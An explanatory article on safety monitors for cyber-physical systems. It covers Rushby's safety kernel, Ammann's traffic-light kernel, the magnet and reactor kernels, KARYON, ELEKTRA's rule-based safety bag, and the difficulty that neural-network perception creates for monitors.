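# Safety monitors in cyber-physical systems: safety kernels, safety bags, guardians and checkers, and the difficulty with learned components

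## What a safety monitor is and the names it has had

A safety monitor is a small, trusted component that checks a machine's behaviour while the machine runs and steps in before the machine does harm. Engineers have built them since the 1980s for cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world, such as trains, reactors, medical devices, robots and aircraft. Many of these machines are safety-critical, a term that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies to systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment.

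A monitor supplements careful engineering. Developers still try to keep faults out of the design, and they test and prove what they can, but they add a monitor because they assume some faults will survive into operation. Masson (2019) points out in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* that no complex system can be considered free of faults. An autonomous robot also meets situations that nobody specified.

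### The basic arrangement

A robot carrying goods across a factory floor where people work uses navigation software to plan its routes and choose its speeds. This software is the monitored function, the component whose behaviour the monitor checks. The designers start with a requirement, "the robot must not collide with a person", and turn it into a condition that a computer can evaluate. Such a condition, which must hold at all times, is called a safety property. In an example from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures.

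A robot that moves at speed v, reacts after a time t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. If t is 0.1 seconds and a is 2 metres per second squared, for example, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only 0.35 metres from half that speed. The monitor applies the brakes when the laser measures an obstacle closer than the stopping distance plus a margin. Without the margin, a small measurement error could make the monitor brake too late.

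Braking is the intervention in this example. Other interventions include blocking a single command, shutting the machine down, or handing control to a backup or a person. The robot's safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm, is standing still. The speed and distance that the monitor reads form its state estimate, which is its current description of the machine and its surroundings. According to Masson, most monitors for autonomous machines use a list of if-then rules like the one in this example.

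Choosing the safe state can be harder than writing the rule. The main intervention available is usually a shutdown, which can be the wrong choice. Masson cites accident research by Malm and colleagues, which found that most injuries in human-robot accidents came from crushing a person against an object. A robot that freezes at that moment keeps the person pinned. A helicopter in flight cannot simply stop either, so Arora and colleagues gave one a library of precomputed emergency trajectories for its safety system to choose from.

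### Simplicity and independence

A monitor adds safety only if engineers have better reason to trust it than to trust the function it checks, and its simplicity gives them that reason. The idea came partly from computer security, where designers build a system around a "security kernel", a small component that guarantees the security of the whole. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, point out the practical advantage that engineers can verify the properties of a small kernel instead of those of a large body of application software. The factory robot's monitor has a one-line rule, so an engineer can examine every case, which nobody can do for the navigation software.

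Safety standards grade components by "safety integrity level" from 1 to 4, and each higher level requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design limits. The National Academies give the examples of traffic lights, which could need level 1, and fly-by-wire flight controls, which would need level 4. Designers typically assign the monitor a high level, so they have to keep it small to meet that level at an acceptable cost.

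Simplicity also limits what a monitor can do. Feth and colleagues, whose work Masson reviews, proposed a supervisor that uses its own model of the surroundings to predict how a situation will develop and rate the risk. This supervisor can detect danger earlier than a fixed threshold can and select a gentler recovery, but it has much more software to verify.

Independence is the other requirement: the monitor and the monitored function must not tend to fail on the same occasions. Suppose that a function fails once in 1,000 uses and that its monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures. The share of uses that end in an unhandled failure is then

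1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

If the monitor misses half of the failures, the result is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000. The function fails no more often than before, but the monitor now cuts unhandled failures by a factor of two instead of a hundred.

The second number in the multiplication is the conditional probability that the monitor misses a hazard, given that the function has failed. Testing the monitor by itself does not measure this. If it misses ten of a thousand staged hazards, engineers may record a miss rate of 1 in 100. That rate applies to the working machine only if whatever makes the function fail does not affect the monitor. If both rely on the same distance sensor and it is wrong, the function drives too fast and the monitor detects no problem.

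Real designs differ widely in how separate the monitor is from the main controller. Masson describes a monitor by Woodman and colleagues that can filter commands or stop a robot, but that shares the controller's view of the system, "therefore potentially the same errors". Tomatis and colleagues put the monitor of a tour-guide robot on its own hardware, where faults in the main software could not reach it, and the robot worked for five months with this monitor among its safety mechanisms. Because of this separation, the monitor could observe little and do little. Masson judges that monitors inside the control software generally detect more and recover better, while a separate monitor can still act when everything else has failed.

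### Missed alarms, false alarms and availability

A monitor can fail to act when it should, which is a missed alarm, or act when it should not, which is a false alarm. A missed alarm may result in a death. A false alarm more often interrupts service, as when a robot halts, somebody restarts it and the goods arrive late. Engineers use "availability" to mean the useful service that the system still delivers despite the monitor's interventions.

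Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because safe operation is much more common than failure. In a million uses, the function described above fails 1,000 times, and a monitor that misses 1 in 100 failures catches 990 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 of the other 999,000 uses, it interrupts the machine unnecessarily 9,990 times, about ten times for every failure it catches. This gives the operator a strong reason to loosen the rule or disconnect the monitor.

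Designers can trade one error against the other. A wider margin around the factory robot means fewer missed alarms but more needless stops, and a monitor that forbade all movement would have no missed alarms. Ferreira and colleagues therefore require a monitor to keep the system out of all safety-critical states, keep the system's availability high, and run within the time and hardware the machine can spare.

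Correct interventions reduce availability too. Masson notes that Wagner and colleagues, who studied the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, worked on reducing false alarms but did not explicitly count the operation lost when the safety system rightly shut the machine down. To reduce these losses, Kane and Koopman proposed a monitor that tolerates brief violations of a rule, then requests a gentle stop, and forces a hard stop only if the gentle one fails. However, the gentle stop runs inside the controller, so it does not help when the controller is at fault.

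### The names

Engineers in different industries developed this arrangement under different names. Ferreira and colleagues list seven and cite one work for each. They cite Rushby for the safety kernel, Klein's chapter on a railway signalling system for the safety bag, and *An Approach to Safety for a Robotic Excavator*, by Pace, Seward and their colleagues (2000), for the safety manager. The guardian agent comes from Fox and Das's book *Safe and Sound*, and the autonomous safety system from an article by Roderick and colleagues on a space robot. The checker comes from *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, by Py and Ingrand (2004), and the emergency layer from Haddadin and colleagues. Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is an eighth design of this kind.

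| Name | Source | Year | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety kernel | Rushby | 1989 | None in particular; a general software structure |
| Safety bag | Klein | 1991 | Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking system |
| Safety manager | Pace and Seward | 2000 | Robotic excavator |
| Guardian agent | Fox and Das | 2000 | AI software in hazardous applications, chiefly medicine |
| Autonomous safety system | Roderick and colleagues | 2004 | Ranger, a robot for servicing satellites |
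| Checker | Py and Ingrand | 2004 | Autonomous robots |
| Emergency layer | Haddadin and colleagues | 2011 | Robot that works beside people |
| Simplex | Sha and colleagues | 1990s | Control systems in general |

"Safety monitor" covers all eight, although they are not interchangeable. Masson treats the safety bag, safety manager, autonomous safety system, guardian agent and emergency layer as names for a component that is separate from the control software. Py and Ingrand's checker is inside that software, between the part that makes plans and the part that carries them out, where it can block a request or interrupt a running task. Simplex includes a second, simpler controller and switches to it when the main one behaves dangerously.

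*Safeguarding autonomous systems*, by Müller, Jung and colleagues, reviewed work published between 2016 and early 2020 on ground vehicles, aircraft, ships, industrial robots and medical systems. It found that no single architecture had emerged that met the safety requirements of all these systems.

### Learned control and learned perception

The most recent source in the table dates from 2011. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet recognised the objects in a standard collection of photographs far more accurately than any earlier method, and engineers began to put such networks into cars, aircraft and robots. A deep neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by computing weighted sums and applying a simple function to the results. The weights are set by an algorithm rather than written by engineers. In the most familiar form of training,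 engineers supply many labelled examples, such as images labelled "pedestrian", and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The finished network contains no written definition of a pedestrian that an engineer could inspect.

According to the National Academies, neural networks have given cyber-physical systems "richer perception" and better controllers. These two uses are very different cases for a safety monitor.

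In learned control, the network receives a state estimate and produces a command. Engineers often train it by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. If such a network chose the factory robot's speed, the monitor could stay the same, because the laser would still measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and the rule would still compare that distance with the stopping distance, however the network chose the speed. Phan and colleagues built on this in their "neural simplex" design, which switches from a learned controller to a simpler, safe one when it detects unsafe behaviour.

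In learned perception, the network produces the state estimate itself, turning camera images or other sensor signals into statements such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Ferreira and colleagues argue that in uncontrolled settings, such as city streets, a machine cannot get this information in any other way. A monitor that applies the rule "brake if a pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance" therefore relies on the network for both the pedestrian's presence and distance. If the network overlooks the pedestrian, the monitor detects no violation. Because the monitor misses every failure of this kind, the rate of unhandled failures in the earlier calculation returns to one in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

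Systems without neural networks can also overlook a person. Masson recounts that in 2016 a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen to the ground, because it had been unable to detect him. A rule about distances protects only the people who appear in the measurements. Learned perception makes more of the state estimate depend on a component that engineers cannot verify.

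Phan and colleagues put a monitor around a neural network used for control, and the survey by Ferreira and colleagues covers dozens of methods for detecting errors in perception. According to the survey, the designers of classical monitors often trusted the state estimate without checking it. But in Masson's account, Woodman's monitor also intervenes when its observations are very uncertain, and a safety kernel by Casimiro and colleagues can widen the safety distances when a distance sensor is faulty. Both precautions depend on some sign that the measurement is bad. A network can be wrong with high confidence and give no such sign, so a monitor needs something other than the network's own output to check the estimate against.

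## The safety kernel: traffic lights, a neurosurgical magnet and a research reactor

The safety kernel is the oldest design in the table above. It guarantees only that certain harmful events cannot happen, but this guarantee holds even if all the other software in the machine is faulty. Both the idea and its main limitation came from computer security.

### From secrets to safety

A computer that holds secrets may run programs that nobody can vouch for, on behalf of users with different clearances. In 1972 the Anderson Panel recommended placing a single mechanism, a "reference monitor", between the programs and the data. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, lists three requirements for the monitor: it must enforce the policy correctly and be small enough for complete analysis, handle every access to the data, and protect itself from modification. A security kernel is software that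 meets these requirements on ordinary hardware. A user can't read a file above their clearance, whatever program they use, because every read goes through the kernel. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, notes that designers of security kernels assume the worst case, in which an adversary wrote all the other software to get past the kernel.

A kernel that withstands hostile software should also withstand software that is merely faulty, and in the 1980s several researchers proposed using such a kernel for safety. The earliest proposal that Ammann cites is "Design for Safe Software", which Nancy Leveson and three colleagues presented in 1983. Rushby presented "Kernels for Safety?" at a symposium in Glasgow in October 1986, three years before it was published.

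Knight and Wika write in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* that most designs called safety kernels offer services, which protect the machine only if the application software uses them properly. A shutdown routine, for example, does nothing if the faulty program never calls it. Rushby's kernel, by contrast, enforces its rules regardless of what the application does.

### Rushby's condition

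Rushby expressed "regardless of what the application does" as a mathematical condition, which Ammann restates. Let P be the safety property, such as "two conflicting traffic lights are never both green". Let op be the set of all operations that the software can carry out, inside or outside the kernel, and let op* be the set of all finite sequences of these operations. The condition is

∀α ∈ op*: P(α).

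In words, P holds after every sequence of operations α, whatever its length and order.

Testing cannot establish that P holds after every sequence of operations, because there are infinitely many sequences. Engineers can instead prove it by showing that P holds when the system starts and that no single operation can make it false. The second step requires one proof for each operation, so a kernel with seven operations needs seven.

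The software outside the kernel may contain thousands of operations that nobody has examined, so it needs a different argument. Ammann requires that the kernel control every variable in P and that nothing outside the kernel be able to make P false. For instance, if only the kernel can write to the memory that holds the light settings, the rest of the software cannot affect P, and the engineer can leave that software out of the proof.

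In a physical machine, it is hard to put every variable under the kernel's control. A kernel controls the commands it sends, but not the temperature of a reactor. Ammann uses this example to distinguish the safety of the system from the property that software can maintain. The engineers want the reactor to shut down if it overheats, but the software can ensure only that it issues a shutdown command within a set time after a sensor reading passes a threshold. If the sensor is wrong or the shutdown equipment jams, the reactor can overheat even though the software meets its condition.

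### Commission and omission

Rushby concluded that a kernel can guarantee the absence of "certain faults of commission", in which software does something it should not. A kernel cannot rule out faults of omission, in which software fails to do something it should.

This limit follows from the condition. The set op* includes sequences in which the outside software stops halfway, and the empty sequence, in which it does nothing. P has to hold after these sequences too, so P cannot require the outside software to do anything.

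Rushby also attributes the limit to the way a kernel influences the software above it, which is "only through the facilities it does not provide". If programs can change a traffic light only through the kernel, and the kernel has no operation for turning a green light straight to red, no program can do so. But withholding one operation cannot make a program carry out another. A kernel can therefore keep processes apart, restrict which of them communicate, or enforce an order such as "ready, aim, fire", but it cannot ensure that the aiming process aims correctly. Rushby considers the objection that a kernel could promote a desired behaviour by offering the only way to achieve it, but regards this as a secondary effect.

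Much of safety engineering concerns things that must not happen. Leveson (1986), in *Building Safe Software*, points out that functional requirements often focus on what a system shall do, while safety requirements must also cover what it shall not do. Leveson's list of the ways control software can cause harm includes starting a device inadvertently or at the wrong time, which a kernel can block. But it also includes failing to perform a required function or to recognise a hazard, which Rushby's kernel does not address.

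*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved a more general version of the result. It considered any mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where a violation is visible after a finite number of steps. It cannot enforce "this good thing eventually happens", because the good thing could always still happen later.

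Schneider also found a difficulty with deadlines, such as a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. The rule has the right form, because a violation is visible as soon as the time runs out. But stopping the program does not prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running. Stopping the program does work if the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, but physical machines have many deadlines in seconds.

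### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann tested the feasibility of Rushby's idea on a traffic light controller. The basic task is simple, but real controllers take input from traffic sensors, a network and a front panel, and must give priority to emergency vehicles. Ammann reports that the source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Even small versions are easy to get wrong. Gowen and Collofello used traffic lights to assess verification techniques in a 1994 study, and most of the program variants had hidden faults that affected safety.

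Traffic lights already had a safety monitor, a separate piece of hardware called the Malfunction Management Unit. It checks the controller's outputs and puts the lights into a flashing mode if it detects conflicting signals, delays that are too short, or problems with the power supply.

A light must stay yellow for a certain time before it turns red, and then stay red for a "clearance" time before a conflicting light may turn green, so that drivers can stop and clear the intersection. Traffic engineers set both times for each direction, between 3 and 25.5 seconds for yellow and between 0 and 25.5 seconds for clearance. The hardware unit does not use these settings and enforces a minimum of 2.6 seconds everywhere. This minimum has to be short because drivers would not tolerate long delays at intersections that do not need them.

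Suppose an engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance for a fast main road. The side road may then turn green 6 seconds after the main road turns yellow. If a software fault shortens this interval to 5 seconds, the hardware unit accepts it, because 5 is more than 2.6. Ammann's kernel rejects it, because the kernel runs inside the controller and has the engineer's settings. For example, if the main road turns red after 4 seconds, it has been red for only 1 second when the software requests green for the side road, and the kernel requires 2.

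The kernel has seven operations. Three of them turn a light green, yellow or red. The others start normal operation, start an automatic flashing mode, register an error and clear an error. Ammann defines P as four properties that must all hold, and the kernel maintains them through checks that it makes before it carries out an operation:

| Property | Operations that could break it | What the kernel checks |
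|---|---|---|
| At least one of any two conflicting lights is red | Turn green; start automatic flashing | Conflicting lights are red; the flashing pattern has a red light in each conflicting pair |
| A light stays red until the clearance time is over | Turn green; start automatic flashing | Conflicting lights have been red for the clearance time |
| A light stays yellow for its full yellow time | Turn red | The light has been yellow for that time |
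| After an error, the lights flash for a minimum period of 6 to 16 seconds | Clear the error | The period is over |

The first two properties do not apply in the flashing mode that follows a start-up or an error, and the yellow rule applies only in normal operation.

The table also shows how short the proof is. To show that a light never leaves red too early, Ammann needs to consider only the last operation in an arbitrary sequence. Only two of the seven operations can change a red light to another colour within the modes that the rule covers, and both check the clearance time first. The exercise also exposed an omission in the specification, which had to state that no direction conflicts with itself. Otherwise, it could require a light to stay red forever.

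Ammann left the minimum green time out of the kernel, although traffic standards require it and an early draft enforced it. Cutting a green light short is not dangerous as long as the yellow and clearance times follow, and it is sometimes necessary to let an ambulance through. A kernel that enforced every requirement in the standard would have prevented the early change.

Ammann tried the kernel on a fault in a published program. Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had used this small traffic light program in 1991 to demonstrate fault tree analysis, which starts from a hazard and works backwards to its possible causes. They found that when requests from the two roads arrived in a certain order, the north-south lights went from green to red without turning yellow. If the program had to change the lights through Ammann's kernel, the kernel would refuse this step, because it turns a light red only from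 yellow. The kernel detects every violation of the four properties while the program runs, including any caused by faults that the analysis missed. The analysis complements the kernel by letting developers repair faults before the lights are in use.

The hardware unit is still needed because the kernel's variables record only the colours that the controller has commanded. A short circuit can light two green lamps even when every command is correct, and only a device that monitors the lamps' actual signals can detect this. Unlike the hardware unit, the kernel can stop a bad command before it reaches the lamps, record it as a software fault, and let the controller try to recover. When the hardware unit intervenes, drivers see the lights fail, and engineers may be unable to tell whether software or wiring caused the failure.

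The kernel also does not ensure that the lights are useful. A controller that leaves the side road on red all day satisfies all four properties. So does one that keeps reporting nonexistent errors, since the kernel accepts an error report at any time and switches to flashing lights. Both behaviors interrupt service at the intersection, which Ammann notes is itself a safety concern.

Ammann's study shows that a kernel of this kind can be specified and checked for a realistic machine. The study consists of a formal specification, informal proofs and a program outline, so it gives no evidence about how often such a kernel would intervene on a real street.

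### The magnet and the reactor

Knight and Wika, at the University of Virginia, studied two machines with more complicated physics. One, the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, was an experimental device for brain surgery that moved a small permanent magnet, the "seed", through brain tissue to a tumour or other target. Six superconducting electromagnets around the patient's head produced the force, and software calculated the current for each one. Knight's *Safety Analysis* describes two X-ray cameras, set at right angles, that located the seed and a set of markers on the patient's skull.

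The other machine was the university's 2-megawatt research reactor. Operators controlled it with three safety rods and a regulating rod. In an emergency the safety rods "scram", meaning they drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

For each machine, Knight and Wika listed the safety policies, their name for the rules that software must enforce to avoid a hazard. They found 42 for the magnet and 43 for the reactor, and expected the reactor's list to grow. The examples they published fall into three groups according to what a kernel would have to do:

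| What the kernel would have to do | Magnet | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a command | Requested current outside −100 to +100 amperes; X-ray source off for less than 0.2 seconds before it comes on again; total X-ray dose of 100 millirem or more | Control rods moving out faster than 1.5 mm per second; withdrawal of a safety rod when the low-power detector registers fewer than 2 counts per second |
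| Shut down when a measurement passes a limit | Seed moving faster than 2.0 mm per second; seed lost by the vision system while it moves | Power above 125% of the maximum; cooling flow below 3,400 litres per minute; inlet water above 105°F (41°C); pool level below 19 feet 3¼ inches (5.87 m) |
| Make sure that something keeps happening | – | Adjustment of the regulating rod at least once per second; response of the reactor to its control settings |

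Another of the magnet's policies required a "reversal check" before each movement. Calculating the currents needed to produce a desired force is complicated, but the reverse calculation is simple. The software therefore calculated the force from the currents and confirmed that its direction was within 5 degrees of the one requested. This check needs much less code than the calculation it verifies, so it is well suited to a kernel.

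Knight and Wika sorted the policies by their position in a fault tree. Such a tree starts with the harm at the top, such as an injury to the patient. It then branches down to events that could cause the harm, such as the seed moving at the wrong time, and to the causes of those events, such as a wrong command or a failed component. They arrived at twelve categories, including system operation, device failure, operator error and the information shown to the operator.

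They planned a prototype kernel that would enforce six of the twelve categories, those nearest the top of the tree and most closely connected with operating the devices. They chose these because devices cause the accidents. A rule that cuts the current when the seed moves too fast applies whether the cause is a programming error, a failed current controller or a surgeon's mistake. They left out the other six because enforcing them would bring less benefit and make the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to verify.

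The team then built a kernel for the magnet, using a program that generated it from a formal specification of the policies. Knight reports "excellent performance" in tests. Wika's 1995 report on the work, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, concludes that a kernel can enforce a significant set of policies, those "directly related to device operation", and can do so reliably despite certain component failures. This guarantee is weaker than Rushby's, which allows for any behaviour outside the kernel. Wika and Knight recognised from working on the device that a real kernel has to coexist with a large amount of operating system and application software of unknown reliability.

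Knight and Wika also hoped for a general kernel that engineers could adapt to a new machine by changing its parameters. In their analysis, the two machines' policies had very similar forms and differed mainly in details such as thresholds. This is encouraging, but the categories that fit both lists of policies came from studying those same lists, so a third machine would have been a better test.

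### What the seed's speed limit depended on

The limit of 100 amperes on each current fits Rushby's condition well, because the kernel can check the current in a command and refuse the command if it is too high. The limit of 2.0 mm per second on the seed fits less well, because the seed's speed is a state estimate that the vision system produces from X-ray images. In effect, the kernel enforces the rule "if the vision system reports a speed above 2.0 mm per second, set the currents to zero".

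Suppose two images taken half a second apart show that the seed has moved 1.5 mm. Its speed is 3 mm per second, and the kernel cuts the currents. If the software mistakenly processes the first image twice, the calculated speed is zero, and the kernel does nothing even though the seed is moving too fast.

The developers were aware of such errors. Knight's *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications* lists the device's hazards, including ghost images, incorrect images, the use of an old image, and mistaking a marker for the seed. Mistaking a marker for the seed would also defeat the speed limit. The markers are attached to the skull, so a vision system that followed one would report almost no movement, however the seed moved.

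If the vision system cannot find the seed while it is moving, the kernel sets the currents to zero. This rule helps when the vision system reports its own failure, but not when it reports a wrong position. The limit on the currents still applies then, because it does not use the images, and it restricts the strength of the magnetic field.

The device therefore had a mild form of the learned-perception problem, well before deep neural networks. It was mild because the developers knew what the seed looked like, chose where to place both cameras, and added markers that showed up clearly on X-rays.

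### Rules that require an action

Several of the reactor's policies test Rushby's limit because they require an action. When the cooling flow falls below 3,400 litres per minute, something has to scram the reactor. Refusing commands does not help, and if the software fails to scram the reactor, that is a fault of omission.

A kernel can satisfy such a rule, whether or not the application software acts, by reading the flow sensor and releasing the rods itself. But the guarantee then depends on the kernel acting in time, as well as on it blocking unsafe commands. If the reactor's kernel stalls, the scram does not happen, whereas a stall in Ammann's kernel only stops the lights from changing, so none turns green at the wrong moment.

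Designers can reduce this risk by making the safe outcome the default. Rushby describes an example from Leveson, in which a program checks a series of reactor measurements and marks those beyond their limits as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the reactor down. The safer method is to begin with every measurement marked as tripped and clear each one only after checking it. If something interrupts the program halfway, the result is an unnecessary shutdown. The more obvious method is to begin with every measurement marked as normal and trip the bad ones, but an interrupted program might then never examine a dangerous reading, and the reactor would keep running. The safer method assumes a watchdog timer, a separate clock that breaks the program out of a stall.

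The policy on the regulating rod is harder to enforce, because it requires a new adjustment every second. Schneider analysed deadlines of this kind. The kernel cannot enforce this one by halting the application software, since halted software does not adjust the rod either. The kernel could make the adjustments itself, but it would then have to contain the control program and would no longer be small. Alternatively, it could time the adjustments and scram the reactor when one is late. The policy then becomes "the reactor must not run for more than a second without an adjustment", which a small kernel can enforce.

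The replacement works only because the reactor has a safe state, and it reduces availability. An adjustment that came even a moment late would shut down the reactor. A machine without a safe state, such as an aircraft in flight, does not have this option. A kernel could block dangerous commands to the control surfaces, but the aircraft also needs a continuous supply of good ones.

### The KARYON project

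In the 2010s the European KARYON project used the name "safety kernel" for a design that works differently. The project developed an architecture for vehicles that exchange information and coordinate their movements. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes the kernel. Masson's review also includes it, as the monitor that widens safety distances when a sensor is faulty.

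The architecture divides each vehicle's software with a "hybridization line". Complex components, such as video processing and wireless communication, are above the line and may be late or wrong. The safety kernel and a few other critical components are below it, and the developers must prove that these components finish on time.

Each function of the vehicle can run at several "levels of service". A vehicle might detect obstacles with a camera and video processing at the higher level, and with a simple distance sensor at the lower one. The lowest level uses only components that the developers trust, so it is always available. For every higher level, engineers write a rule for when it is safe to use. In one example, a vehicle may follow the one in front at a shorter distance only if the validity (a quality score) of its sensor data is above 70. Otherwise it returns to the longer distance.

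The kernel runs in a repeating cycle. It collects validity scores and checks that the components above the line have delivered their data on time. It then evaluates the rules and chooses the highest level of service they allow. When several components supply the same measurement, such as the distance ahead, it also selects which value to pass on.

The cycle has to be short, because its length determines how long the vehicle may continue at an unsafe level. Casimiro and colleagues measured how long the kernel took with 1 to 100 simple rules, and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of rules. With 100 rules, it took about 6 milliseconds on a processor built from reconfigurable logic and at most 0.3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. The slower processor could handle about 1,000 rules in a vehicle that had to react within 60 milliseconds.

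Casimiro and colleagues also addressed the possibility that the kernel might fail to act. A separate hardware circuit monitors the kernel's processor and signals a violation if a cycle takes too long or if more data arrives than the design allows. The circuit only detects the problem. They acknowledge that there may be no suitable response, because the designers did not foresee such a situation.

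KARYON's kernel avoids some of the limits of Rushby's. It can keep a vehicle in service by increasing the following distance, where a kernel that can only refuse commands might have to stop it. It also treats a component that falls silent as a failure it must handle. But it loses the guarantee that holds whatever the other software does, because it adjusts components that still control the vehicle directly, whereas Rushby's kernel is the only route to the devices it protects. Its decisions also depend on information from above the line, so a wrong distance still satisfies the rule if it arrives on time with a high validity score.

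## The safety bag and the guardian agent: checkers written as expert systems

The kernels for the traffic lights and the magnet used conventional program logic. In the 1980s, engineers in Austria had already built an expert system to check the commands of a railway signalling system called ELEKTRA. Expert systems, a leading form of artificial intelligence at the time, reach conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. Medical researchers in London later proposed a similar checker for software that recommends treatments.

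### What an interlocking does

A railway interlocking controls a station's signals and points, the movable rails that let a train change tracks, so that trains can't receive conflicting routes. Track circuits detect whether a train is on a given section of track.

Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, describe the process at Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. One route leads from a signal called KM to track 045. When a dispatcher requests it, the interlocking takes four steps:

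1. It checks that no other route has reserved the points and track sections that this one needs.
2. It commands four sets of points to move to the right positions.
3. It compares the positions that the points report with the ones it commanded.
4. It turns signal KM green.

The interlocking also locks each segment of the route and releases it only after the train has left it. The safety properties are easy to state: two trains must never occupy the same section, points must never move under a train, and a signal may turn green only if every section of its route is clear.

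Making the software satisfy these properties is harder. Busard and colleagues note that reviewers and testers can easily find a missing condition for a green signal. Errors that arise when several commands overlap are much harder to find because there are too many combinations to test by hand.

### One command through ELEKTRA

Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signalling, began developing ELEKTRA in 1985. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe it as a two-channel system based on "design diversity", in which the channels are designed differently so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The logic channel performs the interlocking functions in procedural code, which the computer follows step by step. The safety channel consists of rules in PAMELA, a language for expert systems, and must approve each command before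 the system carries it out. Klein (1991) calls this channel the "safety bag".

The Belgian routes can illustrate how the two channels work together. Suppose the route from KM to track 045 is in use when a dispatcher requests another route, from signal CM to track 044. The two routes share several sets of points. The logic channel should refuse the request, but because of a programming fault it overlooks the existing reservation and issues a command to move the points. The safety channel compares this command with its record of the station's state. In ordinary words, one of its rules might be:

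*If a command would move a set of points, and a route in use has locked those points, reject the command.*

Both conditions hold, so the safety channel rejects the command. The points stay where they are and signal CM stays red. If the first train had already left and released the points, the rule would not apply and the safety channel would allow the command.

Unlike in procedural code, the engineer writes each rule separately, and the expert system finds the rules whose conditions match the current facts. The engineer therefore doesn't have to foresee the order in which requests arrive. The error in this example's logic channel came from an order that hadn't been foreseen.

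Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, described the prototype at a symposium in 1986, when the company was still called ITT-Austria. The prototype used an earlier rule language, OPS83. They expected it to need about 100 to 200 safety assertions, each written as a rule. That is more than the seven operations of Ammann's traffic light kernel, but specialists can still read the rules one by one.

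### The definition in the safety standard

The safety bag became a general technique in IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The 2000 edition of Part 7, a catalogue of techniques, defines a safety bag as "an external monitor, implemented on an independent computer to a different specification", and cites only a 1986 conference paper on using artificial intelligence to improve software safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces the text of this edition.

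According to the definition, the safety bag ensures only that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If a dispatcher requests track 2 and the logic channel sets up a clear route to track 3, the train goes to the wrong platform but breaks no collision rule. Rushby's kernel has the same limit, but the standard also requires either the safety bag or the main computer to bring the system back to a safe state when the main computer is entering a hazardous one.

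The safety bag differs from "diverse programming", another technique in the catalogue, because it is built "to a different specification". In diverse programming, several teams write complete programs from the same specification, and the system compares their results. The standard warns that this does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification. A safety bag has a better chance of catching such errors, because its developers start from a separate statement of what must never happen.

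IEC (2010) replaced this text with a second edition under the same title. The new edition renames the technique "diverse monitor" and extends the entry to monitors that share a computer with the function they check, provided developers can show the two are independent.

### Triplicated hardware and the field record

When two channels must agree, the failure of either one can stop the trains. A station's safe state is every signal at red, but the railway then provides no service. ELEKTRA's designers therefore added hardware that keeps working when a computer breaks down, which Kantz and Koza call "actively triplicated redundancy with on-line recovery". Three computers do the same work at the same time, and a failed computer can rejoin the others without stopping the system.

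Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer explain the benefit of a third computer in their account of a later railway platform by Thales. If two computers disagree, the system can detect the failure but cannot tell which one is right, so it has to stop. With three, it can follow the majority and continue. If each computer is out of action 1% of the time, for example, and the breakdowns are independent, at least two of the three are out of action about 0.03% of the time:

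3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

This calculation applies to worn-out parts and other physical faults, but not to programming mistakes, because all three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. If the logic channel's program grants two conflicting routes, all three copies grant them and the vote is unanimous. Only the safety channel, which runs a different program, can then prevent a collision.

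The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and Kantz and Koza counted about 15 by 1995. These systems showed that a rule-based checker could keep up with a working railway, which was uncertain when the project began, but they had run for too little time to show that the design was as safe as a railway requires. According to the 2000 standard, demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 300 runs without a failure, or about three divided by the rate. The highest safety integrity level, which Gerstinger and colleagues say interlockings must meet, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of continuous operation. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about 300 million hours without such a failure. Fifteen systems running for six years would accumulate fewer than 800,000 hours.

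Confidence in ELEKTRA therefore has to come mainly from its design, including the assumption that its two channels rarely make the same mistake.

### Programs that fail together

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for diverse programming in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

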